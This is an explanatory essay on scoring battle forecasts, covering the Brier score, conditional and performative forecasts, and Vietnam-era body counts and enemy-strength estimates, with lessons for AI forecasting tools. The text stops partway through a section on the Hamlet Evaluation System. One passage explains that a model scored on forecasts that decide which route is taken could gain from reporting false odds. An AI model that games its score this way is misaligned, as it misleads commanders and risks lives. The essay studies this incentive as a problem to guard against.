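# What quantitative war modeling since Vietnam teaches about AI forecasts of battle casualties and success

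## What a battle forecast is and how it is scored

A battle forecast is a prediction of the losses or success of a military action, such as that an assault has a 70% chance of taking a town or that between 200 and 500 of the attackers will be killed. Commanders have always made such forecasts, mostly in their heads. Since the Second World War, analysts have also made them with explicit arithmetic, and AI systems now produce them faster and in larger numbers than a staff can. How useful these AI forecasts are depends on how good they are, which is harder to measure than it looks, and on what commanders do with them.

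The arithmetic reached the top of the Pentagon through systems analysis, which compares military options by explicit estimates of their cost and effect. It grew out of wartime operations research, which improved bombing patterns, submarine searches and convoy escorts when officers had too little experience with new weapons, above all radar. After the war RAND, a research organisation working for the US Air Force, applied the approach to weapons still years from use, and then to strategy. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968) describes how Charles Hitch left RAND in 1961 to become comptroller of the Defense Department and brought with him a budgeting system that tied spending to analyses of the alternatives. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, put it in place in under two years. The economist Alain Enthoven, also from RAND, ran McNamara's Systems Analysis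 office. According to *Too Little McNamara?*, Time's review of a book Enthoven later co-wrote, the office's job was to estimate what forces and weapons the country required in relation to their mission and cost.

Enthoven did not think analysis could pick a national strategy. In 1964, Enthoven wrote that an analyst can find the best way to hunt submarines in a given area because this requires only one value judgment, that sinking them is desirable. At the level of policy, "analysis can only trace out implications of alternative policies". A battle forecast likewise predicts the consequence of an option, and someone still has to choose between the options.

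### Measures, forecasts and conditional forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "The enemy will lose 2,000 men next month." Adding "if we attack through the valley" makes it a conditional forecast, which applies only if that plan goes ahead. A commander choosing between plans needs a conditional forecast for each. A body count, the number of enemy dead that a unit reports, describes the past and may be wrong. It becomes a forecast only when somebody adds a claim about what will follow, such as that an enemy losing men at this rate will give up within a year.

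A headquarters uses all three in its ordinary work. A US Army staff prepares several candidate plans, called courses of action, and plays through each one in a war game in which officers act out both sides move by move. In *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, the intelligence officer plays the enemy commander, tries to win, and projects enemy losses, while the personnel officer estimates the unit's own. The game should give the staff a projected duration and the percentage of the enemy force defeated, in each critical event and overall. These are conditional forecasts, since another plan would give other figures. The staff then looks for the plan with the highest probability of success against the enemy's most likely response and against the most dangerous one, and the commander decides. The staff makes plain forecasts earlier, when it works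 out what the weather will do and what the enemy probably intends. It uses measures of the past during the operation, when it compares events with its forecasts.

The procedure behind the phrase "highest probability of success" is inexact. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat, points out that US doctrine contains no formal method for estimating combat power. Officers rely on judgment instead, even though their estimates heavily influence who wins the staff's war games. According to an article in a U.S. Army bulletin, the games depend on ad hoc rules and on the hope that someone on the staff is interested in war-gaming. An AI forecast at this level would therefore replace an officer's estimate, which nobody has scored either.

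### Three ways an AI system arrives at 70%

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews the AI tools that governments and companies were proposing for commanders. Some of these tools would forecast combat outcomes and a plan's chance of success. An AI system can produce these forecasts in three different ways.

A language model, which learns from very large amounts of text, can read a description of the situation and give a probability, much as a human expert would. That probability need not be based on a count of past cases, so the only good reason to trust it is a record of accurate earlier forecasts.

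A statistical model uses data on past conflicts to find how features such as force size, terrain or recent violence were related to outcomes, then applies that pattern to the new case. A 70% forecast from such a model means that roughly seven in ten similar past cases turned out that way. But CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published a version of the same review, warns that combat data are scarce and that deception and uneven sensor coverage skew the data that exist.

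A simulation starts from a combat model, a set of equations or rules that predicts losses and movement from forces and conditions. The computer runs the model a thousand times with different random numbers, and if the attack succeeds in 700 runs, the forecast is 70%. That figure is a frequency within the model, so if a rule is wrong, more runs make the forecast more precise without correcting the error. The error could be large. Quade and Boucher's book reports one analyst's estimate that someone before the Second World War who knew the weapons, their probabilities of killing and the number of people exposed to each would still have underestimated Soviet deaths by a factor of three to four.

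A developer can combine the methods, for instance by having language models play the commanders inside a simulation. For any method, Probasco and colleagues distinguish predictions based on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from predictions about what people will do. Citing earlier research, they note that few models that predict human behavior have been adequately validated at the tactical or operational level. Even a perfect model would leave some uncertainty. Tossing a fair coin many times makes an observer surer that the chance of heads is 50%, but it doesn't help the observer predict the next toss.

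### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

If a forecast gives an assault a 70% chance of success, a single result cannot show that the number was wrong, because the assault either succeeds or fails. Testing a forecaster takes many forecasts, each about an event defined clearly enough that people who disagreed beforehand would agree afterwards on whether it happened. Probasco and colleagues retell the story of King Croesus, whom an oracle assured that if he marched on Persia he would destroy a great empire. He marched, and the empire he destroyed was his own. The oracle's forecast cannot be scored, because it would have come true whichever side won.

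Forecasters have two separate virtues. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the events given 70%, about 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability of forecasts to separate the cases that succeed from the cases that fail. The Brier score mixes the two. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

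Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The US intelligence community used this rule to pick the winners of its geopolitical forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015, as *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* recounts. (Some authors add up the gaps for both outcomes, "it happens" and "it does not", which doubles every figure.)

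Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten assaults, and seven succeed. Each success adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each failure adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The total is 0.63 + 1.47 = 2.10, and the average is 0.21. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a commander can't use them to decide which three assaults to cancel, because all ten have the same probability.

A piece of algebra that goes back to Murphy in 1973 shows where the 0.21 comes from. Put the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability *p*. Let *w* be a group's share of all forecasts, *q* the frequency of success within it, and *ȳ* the overall frequency of success. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the result in a few lines. The expected score within a group is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and averaging over the groups gives

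Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term, reliability, penalizes poor calibration. The second, resolution, rewards discrimination. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the events. If seven of ten assaults succeed, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for every forecaster. Two invented forecasters show how widely calibration and discrimination can diverge.

| Forecaster | Forecasts for the ten assaults | Reliability (penalty) | Resolution (reward) | Brier score |
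|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Sorting | 100% for five that all succeed; 40% for five of which two succeed | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Timid | 60% for the seven that succeed; 50% for the three that fail | 0.187 | 0.21 | 0.187 |

The flat forecaster does exactly as well as someone who knows only the average rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses that as the benchmark, so a useful forecaster should score below the uncertainty term. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) makes the same point about football matches, where a constant forecast can have perfect calibration but no discrimination. A commander with the sorting forecaster's numbers can cancel the five doubtful assaults, avoiding all three failures but giving up two successes. No score can determine whether that is a good trade, because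 it depends on how much harm a failure does.

The timid forecaster's probabilities are badly calibrated but still useful, because anyone who noticed that 50% always went with failure could cancel exactly the three operations that would fail. Once a record exists, poor calibration can often be repaired by relabelling the numbers, but relabelling can't fix a lack of discrimination, because ten identical forecasts would all get the same new number.

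Flat forecasts can be useful. A commander who had assumed that nine in ten assaults would succeed might respond to a 70% forecast by keeping a larger reserve or calling off the whole series. But ten assaults are weak evidence that 70% was right. If each assault had only a 50% chance of success, and the assaults were independent, seven or more would still succeed in about 17% of such sets of ten.

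The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. This matters when they have reasons to shade their numbers. By the algebra above, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. An officer who believes 70% but reports 90% to please a general expects a score of 0.25 instead of 0.21.

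Losses are quantities, but an analyst can turn them into a yes-or-no event, such as more than 500 dead, and score the forecast of that event. Alternatively, the forecaster can give ranges. If each range carries 80% confidence, about 80% of the true figures should fall inside their ranges. If two forecasters both meet that standard, the one with the narrower ranges is more useful.

### The plan that nobody carries out

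The scoring described so far works only if the forecast event has a chance to happen, and events forecast for a commander usually don't. If a staff forecasts the results of three plans and the commander carries out one, the forecasts for the other two can't be checked against a result.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a mathematical analysis of forecasts that change what they predict. If a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing, and distancing prevents the cases, the forecast turns out wrong. In the paper's simplified example, a forecast of few cases is also wrong, because nobody then keeps a distance, so no number is correct. Similarly, a forecast of heavy losses can get an attack cancelled, and the losses then don't happen. The paper proposes forecasting the outcome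 under each policy instead, such as many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts can be correct, provided they affect the outcome only through the choice of policy. That condition is doubtful in battle, because a 90% forecast of success may lead officers to rehearse a plan less even if they don't change the plan itself.

Boeken and colleagues distinguish two ways a conditional forecast can be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right about the actions people may still take after seeing it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions they will then certainly not take. Experience can check only the first, and the Brier score stops rewarding honesty when the forecast decides which action is taken. Suppose a commander must attack by one of two routes and always picks the one with the higher forecast. The attack has a 60% chance of success by the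 northern route and 10% by the southern. An honest forecaster sends the commander north and expects a score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A forecaster who gives the north 5% and the south 10% sends the commander south, where the attack will probably fail, but expects a better (lower) score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false forecast for the north is never tested because the commander never attacks there. Training an AI model on the same score would push it toward the same kind of false forecast if its own forecasts decided the route.

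*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes the known remedy, which is to choose partly at random so that every option has some chance of being tried. This is easy in a simulator, but an army is very unlikely to send a battalion by the route it thinks worse in order to grade a forecast.

The record also misleads about the plans that do go ahead, because commanders do not choose them at random. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred plans a 70% chance of success, and seventy would succeed if tried. The commander carries out the fifty for which scouts report good ground, and forty-five succeed. The recorded success rate is 90%, so the model's 70% looks far too cautious. Someone who raised the model's forecasts to 90% would be badly wrong about the other fifty plans, of which only twenty-five would have succeeded.

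Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether an outside observer could learn who is better informed, the person deciding or an adviser whose advice may go unused. The main example is a government and its opposition, but a commander and an AI adviser fit the model well enough. If both only name the option they think best, the observer cannot tell from the record whether following the adviser would have turned out better. A scoring test can identify the better-informed party when the two commit themselves at the same time, but in general not when one responds to the other. With two options, no such test can also guarantee that a decision-maker intent on passing it achieves more than half of the best attainable results, and tossing a coin already achieves half.

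### Answering for the choice

Babichenko observes that a person whose decision ends badly can always argue that another choice would have ended worse. Anyone who has to explain a defeat can use this argument, because the alternative was never tested. They can also use a forecast as an excuse. Quade and Boucher anticipated this in their 1968 book, which warned that a weak, careless or busy administrator may hand part of the job's responsibilities to the analyst or to a model.

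Responsibility laundering means presenting a human choice as the output of a method or a machine, so that nobody answers for it. An example is a commander who chose the model, the plan and the risk, then explains a failed assault by saying "the model gave it 70%".

The nearest scholarly definition of laundering comes from Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. Their example is a department chair who wants to abolish a subject and hands the decision to a committee already certain to abolish it. Using a committee or an algorithm becomes wrong, in their account, when someone credits it with neutrality or reliability in a way that hides their own part, and then fails to give a proper account of what happened. By this definition, a commander who can explain why 70% was good enough, and for what, is not laundering. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026),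 from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, argues that any accountability gap around military AI comes from institutional choices, not from the technology, and that people are tempted to use machine outputs, including confidence scores, as "moral insulation".

Any army that gives its commanders AI forecasts therefore faces the questions of how calibrated forecasts would change decisions and who would be accountable for the results. Six decades of quantitative war modeling bear on both.

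## Body counts and the war of attrition in Vietnam

In 1965 the United States went from advising South Vietnam's army to fighting alongside it against the Viet Cong guerrillas in the south and the regular army of North Vietnam. American troop numbers in South Vietnam rose from 23,300 to 184,300 that year. The generals who asked for these troops forecast how they would win, and a few civilian officials wrote down the odds of the war going well.

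### The crossover point and the breaking point

Washington never allowed the army to launch a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos, and the south had no front line to push forward. In *The War in Numbers*, a history of the war's statistics, Moïse explains that the American military placed much of its hope in attrition instead.

The plan depended on two thresholds. The first was the crossover point, at which an enemy loses fighters faster than it can replace them. War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, describes this as an equation comparing the soldiers North Vietnam could recruit, train and send south with those the Americans could kill, capture or deter. The second was the breaking point, at which the enemy's leaders decide that the war is no longer worth the deaths. A government can keep fighting after its army starts to shrink, or give up long before it runs out of men.

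The crossover point became an official target in February 1966. At a meeting in Honolulu, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave a list of goals for the year to General William Westmoreland, head of the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. One goal was to inflict losses as fast as the enemy could put men into the field. Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, points out that the list had other goals too, such as raising the share of the population living in secure areas, and that the army never measured its progress by body counts alone. But Westmoreland took the goals in sequence, starting with killing enemy troops.

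*Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, describes Westmoreland's three-phase plan of August 1965. The plan assumed that the Viet Cong had a breaking point. They would fight until they were convinced they could not win militarily, and would then be unwilling to endure more punishment. American and allied forces would halt the losing trend by the end of 1965, go on the offensive in the first half of 1966, and, if the enemy persisted, destroy what remained of it in another year to a year and a half. The plan gave no probability of success. Most readers have taken it as a forecast of victory by the end of 1967, though Westmoreland later disputed that reading.

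Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, reconstructs the reasoning behind this assumption. The Americans wanted only to stop Hanoi from taking the south, not to overthrow its government, so Hanoi could stop fighting and keep its state. Its forces might fade away, as Communist guerrillas had in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines. It might accept a settlement, as the Communist side had in Korea. Or the Soviet Union might tire of the cost and press Hanoi to be moderate.

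### The odds of 1965

John McNaughton, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, was more careful than the generals. On 13 July 1965 he sent McNamara a memorandum that gave probabilities for three outcomes if the United States sent more than 400,000 troops. According to the Pentagon Papers, he "dared to attach a probability" to these outcomes. *Chapter VI Numbed* (2011), part of a biography of McNaughton, lists the probabilities.

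| Year | Success | Inconclusive | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| 1967 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| 1968 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

McNaughton defined success as a South Vietnamese government in control of the whole country, with the Viet Cong's units disarmed, infiltration from the north stopped, and terrorism reduced to little more than a rural police problem. He defined collapse as the fall of that government and an American defeat. These definitions are clear enough to score the forecast against. In the table, the chance of collapse doubles while the chance of success also grows. McNaughton expected a bigger war to become more decisive, but he was not sure which side it would favour.

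These forecasts were conditional, and the United States met or nearly met the condition, with 385,300 troops in Vietnam at the end of 1966 and 485,600 a year later. It did not achieve success in any of the three years, so McNaughton's Brier score for that outcome is the average of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.25, which is 0.15. An official who had forecast success at 90% each year would have scored 0.81. This comparison makes McNaughton look slightly better than it should, because three forecasts about one war are closer to one test than to three.

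The odds McNamara gave are harder to establish. Mueller reports that at the end of 1965 McNamara saw a fifty-fifty chance of success by early 1967. McNamara's own account, in an October 1966 memorandum excerpted in Macmillan's *Reading the American Past*, is gloomier. It puts the odds at about even that early 1967 would bring a military stand-off, even with the extra troops McNamara was then recommending. Even odds of a stand-off imply a lower chance of success, because the other half also has to cover every outcome worse than a stand-off.

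Others also doubted the plan. General Harold Johnson, the army's chief of staff, estimated in March 1965 that victory could take 500,000 troops and as long as five years. In April the director of the CIA, John McCone, argued that sending troops on the offensive without much heavier bombing would lead to requests for ever more men. Time's *Pentagon Papers* quotes him as expecting these to come "without materially improving the chances of victory". George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, thought that more battalions would only make an eventual withdrawal harder, and the Pentagon's own war games had pointed to a similar risk in 1964.

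The people deciding had a fair idea of the risk, but it made little difference, partly because the numerical estimates were lost on the way to the president. McNaughton, McNamara's adviser, had put the chance of success at 20% for the following year and at no better than 50% for 1968. A week after McNaughton's table, McNamara sent President Johnson a memorandum that recommended the build-up. According to Vassar's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara’s Memo to President Johnson*, it called the programme "likely to bring about a success in Vietnam". Johnson could read "likely" as 60% or as 90%, and nobody could later score the forecast. The advice to Johnson did contain warnings. Sage American History's *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965* includes one that the Viet Cong might find ways to keep fighting "almost indefinitely" despite high losses. When Johnson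 asked in December whether there was no sure military victory, McNamara agreed that there was none and added, "We have been too optimistic."

Officials wanted more than success. In a March 1965 memorandum, McNaughton had also put percentages on America's reasons for fighting: 70% to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20% to keep South Vietnam out of Chinese hands, and 10% to let its people enjoy a better and freer life. These percentages are weights on values, so no outcome could prove them wrong. McNaughton added that even if the war went badly, the United States must come out of it looking like a "good doctor" who had kept promises, taken risks and got bloodied. For someone with those priorities, a 50% chance of success could be reason enough to send 400,000 troops, and a perfectly calibrated forecast would not have changed that judgment.

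The written odds survive, but a record of the decision to enter combat is harder to find. According to McNaughton's diary, McNamara remarked in February 1966 that there was "not a piece of paper" showing when the United States had changed from an advisory role to a combat role.

### How MACV counted the dead

MACV needed to know how many of the enemy it was killing to judge whether it was nearing the crossover point. It relied mainly on the body count, but added an allowance for the wounded. For every 100 known dead, it assumed that another 28 would die of their wounds after evacuation or remain permanently disabled. By 1967 it had raised the allowance to 35.

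A report of 1,000 bodies therefore became an estimate of 1,280 losses under the old rule and 1,350 under the new one, an increase of more than 5% for the same body count. The allowance also multiplied errors, so if a battalion invented 100 bodies, the estimate of enemy losses rose by 135 under the new rule.

Some battalions invented body counts. MACV pressed its commanders for high counts, and Moïse writes that an officer who failed to deliver them damaged his chances of promotion. Some officers included civilians caught in the crossfire. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled telling headquarters by radio after a fight that he had no body count. Headquarters told him to make one up, so he would give a figure such as 250 to end the call.

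Judging units by body count created a feedback loop, in which the score changed decisions and those decisions changed the next score. It affected what soldiers did as well as what they reported. The same thing happened at sea after American advisers began in 1964 to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched. The patrols moved to crowded fishing grounds, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from waters where they were more likely to meet the Viet Cong.

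The best-known case on land is the 9th Infantry Division under General Julian Ewell, who heavily emphasized the body count and later defended it. Guernica's *Anything That Moves* reports that soldiers could earn passes to a beach resort, medals, extra beer or light duty for producing bodies. One officer of the division kept a patrol out because he knew he would be in trouble if he came back without a body or a prisoner. Ukraine's current points system also ties rewards to confirmed kills.

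The 9th Division's Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, drew suspicion because the division reported many more bodies than captured weapons. Units had to hand in captured rifles but not bodies, and Moïse considers the figures for captured weapons much more reliable than those for enemy dead. A large gap between the two suggests that a unit was inventing bodies or killing unarmed people, but it isn't conclusive, since soldiers rarely collected rifles from places that artillery or aircraft had hit.

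### How wrong was the total?

Mueller reports two studies that tried to check the 1966 body count against the same 70 captured enemy documents. One, apparently done for Westmoreland, confirmed the count to within 1.8%. The other, by Enthoven's Systems Analysis office, concluded that the count overstated enemy deaths by at least 30%. Systems Analysis had less stake in the count being accurate, which is a reason to favor its estimate, but the disagreement also shows that the documents were open to very different interpretations.

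In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a former officer, sent a questionnaire to the 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Two-thirds replied, and of those, 61% said the body count was "often inflated", 26% said it was accurate within reason, and 3% thought it too low. One general called it "a fake". Mueller notes that the question was flawed because a general could reasonably believe both that units often inflated the count and that the total was about right.

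The overall total may well not have been exaggerated, even though many individual reports were. Moïse agrees that many reports were wildly exaggerated but doubts that the total was. Fewer than half of the Communist soldiers who died can have died where American or South Vietnamese soldiers could count them. Artillery and bombs killed men where nobody inspected, survivors carried bodies away, and disease killed others. In Moïse's judgment, these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones. War on the Rocks also argues that the American estimates were probably off by no more than 15 or 20%, because the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more conservative.

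The official total of 950,765 Communist battle deaths from 1965 to 1974 is disputed. Reducing it by 30% leaves about 666,000. The historian Guenter Lewy subtracted a further third as civilians, leaving 444,000. Mueller objects that the 30% reduction already allowed for civilians, so Lewy counted some of them twice. Mueller estimates 500,000 to 600,000 deaths. In 1969, with six years of war to go, North Vietnam's commander, General Giap, told an interviewer that a figure of half a million was "quite exact".

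If Moïse is right that overcounts and undercounts cancelled out in the total, the body count could be an adequate estimate of national losses and still fail completely to distinguish effective units from ineffective ones. That would change the usual lesson of Vietnam, which is that commanders relied on a false number. For example, if one battalion kills 20 men and reports 100, while another kills 100, mostly with artillery, and finds only 20 of them, the reports add up to the correct total of 120. But a general who uses them to decide whom to promote, or whose tactics to copy, will choose the wrong battalion. An AI model trained on such reports to predict which operations succeed would instead learn to predict which units exaggerate.

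Even an army's count of its own side's dead can be wrong. Late in 1967, MACV discovered that its figures for South Vietnamese combat deaths left out men who died after reaching medical care. The correction raised the 1966 total by 26%, from 9,469 to 11,953. The low figures had encouraged American complaints that South Vietnam's army was not doing its share of the fighting.

### The dispute over enemy strength

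The best test of the crossover forecast was the enemy's strength, which had to fall if the Communists were losing fighters faster than they replaced them. According to a State Department study at the National Security Archive, estimated Communist strength rose at first, from 160,000 in March 1965 to roughly 260,000 in February 1966. Some of that rise may reflect units that intelligence officers had been slow to find.

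MACV's total for enemy strength combined some careful work with a lot of guessing. Its January 1966 figure of 79,600 regular combat troops came from a section that tracked enemy units one by one. Moïse thinks this figure was too low, but closer to reliable than any MACV had issued before. MACV also reported 39,175 political personnel and did not change that number until October 1967. Its figure for guerrillas and militia reached 112,760 in May 1966 and then stopped changing too. MACV included these numbers in a total it gave to the press.

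By May 1967 MACV's intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, had better estimates of enemy strength, which roughly doubled the political category and raised the count of guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, and blocked the change. Over the summer the CIA pushed for higher figures in a series of conferences. MACV's analysts, under pressure from above, argued for numbers they believed were unrealistically low, but even the lowest they could defend implied a total well over 400,000, compared with the official 297,000. McChristian's successor, General Phillip Davidson, told his officers that headquarters would not accept a number "in excess of the current strength figure carried by the press".

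MACV solved the problem by changing what it counted. Its total for enemy strength in September 1967 was 295,840. In October its figures for guerrillas and support troops rose significantly, but the total fell to 235,852 because it no longer included the militias or the political personnel. A reader comparing the two totals would have seen enemy strength fall by about a fifth. One argument for leaving out part-time village militia was that they were not soldiers in the ordinary sense, but when Westmoreland and his deputy, General Creighton Abrams, suggested dropping the militias, they also warned that the media would react badly to a higher total.

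The pressure for lower estimates then spread to the remaining categories. In August Davidson had told his officers that the figure for combat strength, and for guerrillas in particular, "must take a steady and significant downward trend", because he was convinced that this reflected the enemy's true state. His expectation was now shaping the estimates that should have tested it. At the end of January 1968, as the Communists launched the Tet Offensive, MACV put the North Vietnamese units in the south at 55,744 men. Within a month its analysts had quietly revised this to 77,800, and by July they were admitting to 93,501, which meant the January figure had missed about two men in five. Moïse suggests that if MACV had acknowledged the build-up, officials might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously.

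Undercounting enemy forces did more harm to the forecast than the body count did. Losses of 100,000 are about a third of an army of 297,000 but only a quarter of an army of 400,000. An enemy whose reported strength falls on schedule also appears to be close to the crossover point, whether or not it is.

Officials had been warned earlier about relying on numbers they wanted to hear. In October 1963, the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics McNamara trusted to show that the war was going badly. McNamara was furious and asked Rusk to make sure it never happened again. By December, McNamara had admitted that the bureau's conclusion was right.

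### Who controlled the losses

Analysts in the Defense Department's Systems Analysis office worked through the manpower figures and found it physically impossible to severely deplete North Vietnam's supply of fighting-age men, as some military leaders thought they could. This objection would have held even if every number were correct.

By a rough calculation, the Communists could replace their dead in an average year, even if the official count was right. Mueller estimates that they could draw on a population of about 20 million. If 1% of these people were men reaching fighting age each year, which is plausible for a young population, and half of those men could serve, there would be 100,000 replacements a year. The official total of 950,765 deaths over ten years averages about 95,000 a year, and Mueller's lower estimate averages between 50,000 and 60,000. Adding prisoners, deserters and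 the disabled would narrow the gap, and losses could exceed replacements in a very bad year.

But Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith argued in their later book about the office's work that the Communists started most of the fighting and so controlled their own losses. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the enemy chose the time, place and duration of about three-quarters of all encounters. More than 96% involved units of company size or smaller.

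Suppose the Communists lose 120,000 men in a year of heavy attacks, and that three-quarters of them die in fights the Communists started. With 100,000 replacements a year, the next moves could go like this:

| Situation | Lost in fights the Communists start | Lost in fights the Americans start | Total lost | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of heavy attacks | 90,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 | −20,000 |
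| Communists halve their attacks | 45,000 | 30,000 | 75,000 | +25,000 |
| Americans double theirs | 45,000 | 60,000 | 105,000 | −5,000 |
| Communists halve theirs again | 22,500 | 60,000 | 82,500 | +17,500 |

Let *U* be the yearly losses the Americans can impose whatever the enemy does, *C* the yearly losses in fights the enemy chooses, and *R* the enemy's yearly replacements. The Communist army shrinks when *U* + *C* exceeds *R*. Since the Communists can reduce *C* almost to nothing, the Americans can only be sure of reaching the crossover point if *U* alone exceeds *R*. In this example, they would have to kill more than 100,000 men a year in fights they choose, over three times as many as they started with. A forecast that extends last year's losses into next year holds *C* constant, even though the enemy can choose to change it.

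The example may understate the American share, which could have been well above a quarter, because bombing and artillery also killed men who had not chosen to fight. The Communists also could not take the south by avoiding battle. In a July 1965 memorandum, McNamara wrote that defeats might drive the Viet Cong "back into the trees" and into the smaller guerrilla war of 1960 to 1964, which he judged South Vietnam could cope with, given American help. But this would not have been the success that attrition promised, because the Communists would still have had an army and could wait. McCone had warned in April 1965 that time would run against the United States.

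### A reasonable mistake?

Mueller argues that officials were wrong, but had good reason, to expect that heavy losses would persuade the Communists to stop sending men, even if they could always find more. In a set of 100 international wars since 1816, compiled by the political scientists David Singer and Melvin Small, hardly any of the hundreds of participants lost as much as 2% of their prewar population in battle. Most of those that did were fighting for survival in the world wars. Germany and the Soviet Union, for example, each lost about 4.4% in the Second World War. Japan surrendered after losing 1.4%. In Korea, the Communist side settled after battle deaths of less than 0.2% of the combined population of China and North Korea. Mueller estimates that the Vietnamese Communists lost 2.5 to 3%, yet they kept fighting for a goal that was far from essential to their state's survival.

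The percentage depends on which population one uses. Mueller counts North Vietnam's 16 million people plus about 4 million southerners who sided with it. If one instead uses the whole population of North and South, about 30 million, the losses come to between 1.7 and 2%, which is still very high compared with the other wars.

A more serious problem is that most of these wars ended before either side reached the limit of the losses it would accept. If a country won after losing 0.5% of its people, its losses don't show whether it would have given up at 3%. If it surrendered because an enemy was about to occupy its capital, they don't show how many deaths it would have accepted in a long war without an invasion. Mueller concedes that many of the wars, including Japan's, were not wars of attrition. The record is therefore good evidence that losses above 2% are rare, but much weaker evidence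 that losses at that level make governments quit. A statistical model fitted to the same hundred wars would probably have led to the same mistake the officials made, unless its designers had treated most of the figures as minimum estimates of the losses each country would accept.

The mistake also became less reasonable as evidence came in, none of which body counts could capture. According to a Department of Defense history, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the war through 1966 and saw heavy enemy losses but no "substantial trend" towards the American objective. Konrad Kellen, who studied interviews with prisoners for RAND, found their morale so resilient that it was hard to see how anyone could break it. North Vietnam's premier told an American reporter in 1966 that the country was preparing for perhaps twenty years of war. As Mueller points out, leaders of every country say such things,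 and Johnson was saying them too. The prisoners' morale was better evidence because it showed that ordinary soldiers agreed with their leaders.

*On Strategy* (Summers, 1982) recounts, without a source, a "bitter little story" that circulated late in the war and is almost certainly a joke. In the story, officials in 1969 fed a Pentagon computer data on the United States and North Vietnam, from population and factories to tanks and ships, and asked when the United States would win. The answer was 1964. In this popular account, the whole failure comes from a computer that predicted certain victory because it had no data on national will. This gets the history wrong, because officials in 1965 knew that will was what mattered, had no way to measure it, and put the odds of success close to even.

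American forecasts of the enemy's breaking point also left out America's own breaking point. Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's president, predicted that the Americans would kill ten Vietnamese for every soldier they lost but would tire first. Mueller estimated that eleven to thirteen Communist soldiers died for every American killed in battle, and that South Vietnamese troops killed many of them. In the first half of 1969, President Nixon ordered his commanders to hold down American casualties and announced that he was withdrawing troops. About 275 Americans a week were dying in combat at the time, down from about 400 in the first half of 1968.

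## The Hamlet Evaluation System and the bombing it guided

The Americans measured progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead, but also by counting how many South Vietnamese lived in places their government controlled. They began the second count in January 1967 with the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), which graded every hamlet that the government at least partly controlled. A hamlet was a settlement of a few dozen to several hundred people, and several hamlets made up a village. From 1970 the grades also influenced where American aircraft dropped their bombs.

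### What the advisers reported

In the first version of the system, the American adviser in each district scored every hamlet each month from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on 18 indicators, nine for security and nine for economic and social development. According to *Hamlet Evaluation System Files*, the US National Archives' guide to the surviving data, a computer converted the total into a letter from A (best) to E. A total of 62 earned a C and 63 a B. A hamlet with 1s on every security indicator and 5s on every development indicator would total 54 and get a C, the same as a hamlet with 3s throughout.

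The army hired a contractor, the Simulmatics Corporation, to check the grades. In 1967 its team interviewed advisers in 40 districts, while Vietnamese students interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) compares the advisers' ratings with new ones the team made from the students' interviews. The advisers' ratings had a correlation of 0.53 (1 would be perfect agreement) with those from the hamlet chiefs' interviews on security, but only 0.30 on development. Ratings from ordinary residents' interviews, which covered fewer topics, had almost no correlation (0.07) with the advisers' overall ratings. The two were within one letter grade of each other in 69% of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67%.

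In mid-1969 the Americans began testing a revised system, in which advisers reported facts instead of assigning grades. They answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly, including how often the enemy had attacked local security forces, whether it collected taxes, whether the hamlet chief stayed overnight and how many households owned a television. They chose from fixed answers such as "no", "sporadically" and "regularly". Advisers and their subordinates gathered the information with South Vietnamese officials by visiting hamlets and talking to residents. A computer then applied the same standard to every hamlet.

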